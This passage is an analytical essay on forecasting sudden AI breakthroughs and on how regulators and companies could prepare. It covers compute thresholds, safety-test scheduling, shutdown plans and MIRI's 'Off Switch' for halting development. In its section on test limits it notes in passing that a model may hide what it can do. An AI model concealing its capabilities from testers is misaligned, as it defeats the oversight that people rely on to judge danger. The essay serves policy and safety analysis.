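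| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their success shows that test scores can be fairly predictable a year ahead, but not whose view of AGI is right, because those who expected such machines later were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. Revenue was harder to predict, even though the companies' growth was already well known.

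AI may soon forecast better than people do. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests AI now matches superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. Cheap, frequent forecasts should help people notice sooner that a trend has steepened. But if the date of a jump is truly random, even a perfect forecaster couldn't predict it.

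### What harm follows

Knowing how capable AI will be is not enough to know what damage it will do. Forecasters in Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and the rating did reach "high". Many had reasoned that models would struggle to devise a truly new threat, which was probably correct. But the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, which these forecasters hadn't expected.

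When the date of a breakthrough is unknown, forecasters can still estimate the risk under slow and fast progress separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the median forecast was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

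A planner can combine these estimates. If the rapid scenario has a 10% chance and the slow one is the only alternative, the risk by 2100 is 2.8%. If the rapid scenario has a 50% chance, the risk is 6%. A planner who doesn't know which of the two probabilities is right still knows the total risk to within about a factor of two, as long as the experts' conditional estimates are sound.

In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions had about the same views on long-term risks as people who did badly, so accuracy over two or three years could not show whose estimates for 2100 to trust. The scenarios also don't specify whether rapid progress comes from a jump or from a steep trend. But the estimates for smaller disasters are high enough to cause concern. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in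 damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%.

### Rules that count FLOP

Some laws use training compute to identify AI models that need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Regulators favor compute because they can estimate it before a model is finished or tested.

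A better algorithm makes compute a less reliable measure of danger. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that both California's law and the EU's cover any model that has it. A method 50 times as efficient would cut the requirement to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. If efficiency triples every year, the requirement falls below California's threshold after about eight months and below the EU's after about two years and nine months.

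Lawmakers can keep up with ordinary progress. California's law provides for yearly reviews of its definitions, and the European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. A jump would leave these officials no time to revise their rules, but a leading company that found the new method would almost certainly use it in a very large training run, so its model would still be above the thresholds. Officials would mostly miss smaller developers, including those who copied the method later. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could learn on a gaming card, training it would use thousands of times less compute than even the European threshold.

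### Tests and margins that follow the trend

AI companies have also scheduled safety tests by compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The company aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because that margin was larger than the fourfold increase allowed between tests, a model that only just passed one test should not have become dangerous before the next. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further refinement. Both companies have since revised their policies.

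A 50-fold gain in efficiency would have put the next model at more than eight times Anthropic's sixfold margin. The rule would still have required a test, because effective compute includes algorithmic gains. But staff would have had to know the size of the gain, and their small experiments would have underestimated it if the method's advantage grew with scale. If tests are scheduled by date, three months apart, a model that becomes dangerous at a random time between them goes untested for six weeks on average.

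Extrapolation can fail in the same way when the margin is a period of time. Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability in 24 months and needs 18 months to prepare for it, so it thinks it can wait six months to start. On the trend of 12x a year used earlier, a 50-fold jump equals about 19 months of growth in effective compute. If the jump comes tomorrow, the company has about five months left for 18 months of work. If it had started a year ago, it would have only six months of work left and would finish about a month late instead of more than a year.

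### Safeguards that don't need a date

Testing a finished model before anyone uses it, even inside the company, doesn't depend on a forecast. Testers examine what the model can do, whether it improved by the expected amount or by ten times as much. Testing before internal use matters because companies use new models for months before releasing them. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, a company could make a breakthrough the day after sending one summary and not have to send the next for almost three months.

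Safety tests have limits. Testers look for dangers they have thought of, a model may hide what it can do, and new software can make a model much more capable after it has passed. A jump makes the first problem worse, since a model that works in an unfamiliar way may have dangers that testers haven't thought of. Testing a surprising model for longer and giving it to fewer users is sensible, but a company racing to release it has a reason to test it quickly and release it widely.

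Monitoring research could give an earlier warning than inspecting finished models. A new method exists before the large model that uses it, and researchers who test it in models of several sizes can see whether its advantage grows with size. An inspector would need access to those experiments, but companies guard the results more closely than almost anything else. The inspector would also have to know where to look, and monitoring a few large laboratories wouldn't help if the breakthrough came from a team nobody had heard of.

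Companies can put some protections in place beforehand, such as secure storage for model weights, restrictions on what AI agents can do internally and a plan for shutting them down. People can also practise their response. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. The commenter suggested choosing an AI milestone ahead of time, even a fairly arbitrary one, and training people to change their behaviour when AI reaches it. This would avoid weeks of argument about what the milestone means, though it can't make the milestone a reliable sign of danger.

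*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, makes the most ambitious proposal. It calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. The team wants governments eventually to use it for a long halt, but argues that even people who reject a halt should want to be able to order one. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, check what people use them for and agree on how to enforce a stop. They would also need an emergency plan, because a breakthrough could require a halt before they had time to negotiate an agreement.

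The Off Switch depends on hardware too. The team notes that governments can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If a new method made a dangerous model possible with a hundred ordinary chips, inspectors would have almost nothing to count. The Off Switch would therefore protect well against a jump at a large laboratory but poorly against a brain-like AI on a gaming computer. It would still help in the second case if governments used it before anyone found the method, but they would have to act without the warning they were hoping for.

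Governments have shown some willingness to intervene. In the 2026 survey about major risks, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order came after the models' release and did not stop any training. It shows that a government can restrict an existing product quickly, but finding and stopping a project it doesn't know about is much harder.

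### The cost of a jump that never comes

Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing the preparations, multiplied by the harm they would prevent, exceeds their cost. Suppose better security costs $100 million and helps only if a breakthrough comes within two years. If the chance of such a breakthrough is 18%, the security pays for itself by preventing an average of about $560 million in damage when one comes. If it would prevent a $100 billion disaster, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough.

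Even that overstates the cost of many precautions, because companies will need them anyway if AI keeps improving steadily. If a company would have to spend the $100 million in two years, spending it today costs only two years' interest, or about $10 million at 5% a year, plus upkeep. For these precautions, the possibility of a jump is mainly a reason to do the same work sooner.

The calculation is less favourable for measures that slow AI down. MIRI's team lists three drawbacks of its proposal: it would delay AI's benefits, it would be difficult to carry out, and a halt is not a complete strategy. The team also rates the danger of locking in bad values or institutions as moderate rather than low. If a year's delay cost the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, a halt would not be worth it to prevent a $100 billion disaster, even a certain one. Only a much larger catastrophe could justify it.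 Building the means to halt costs far less than halting, so somebody can consistently support building them while thinking a halt is premature.

If officials announce that a breakthrough is near and none comes for ten years, people may ignore the next warning. Yet even if breakthroughs come at an average rate of 0.1 a year, there is a 37% chance of a decade without one. Officials would do better to publish the probability and say in advance that a quiet decade would not prove them wrong. A breakthrough could also make some precautions outdated. Safety tests written for language models may be useless for an AI that learns in some other way, but locks on the data centre, limits on what a program can reach and practised emergency plans will probably still work.
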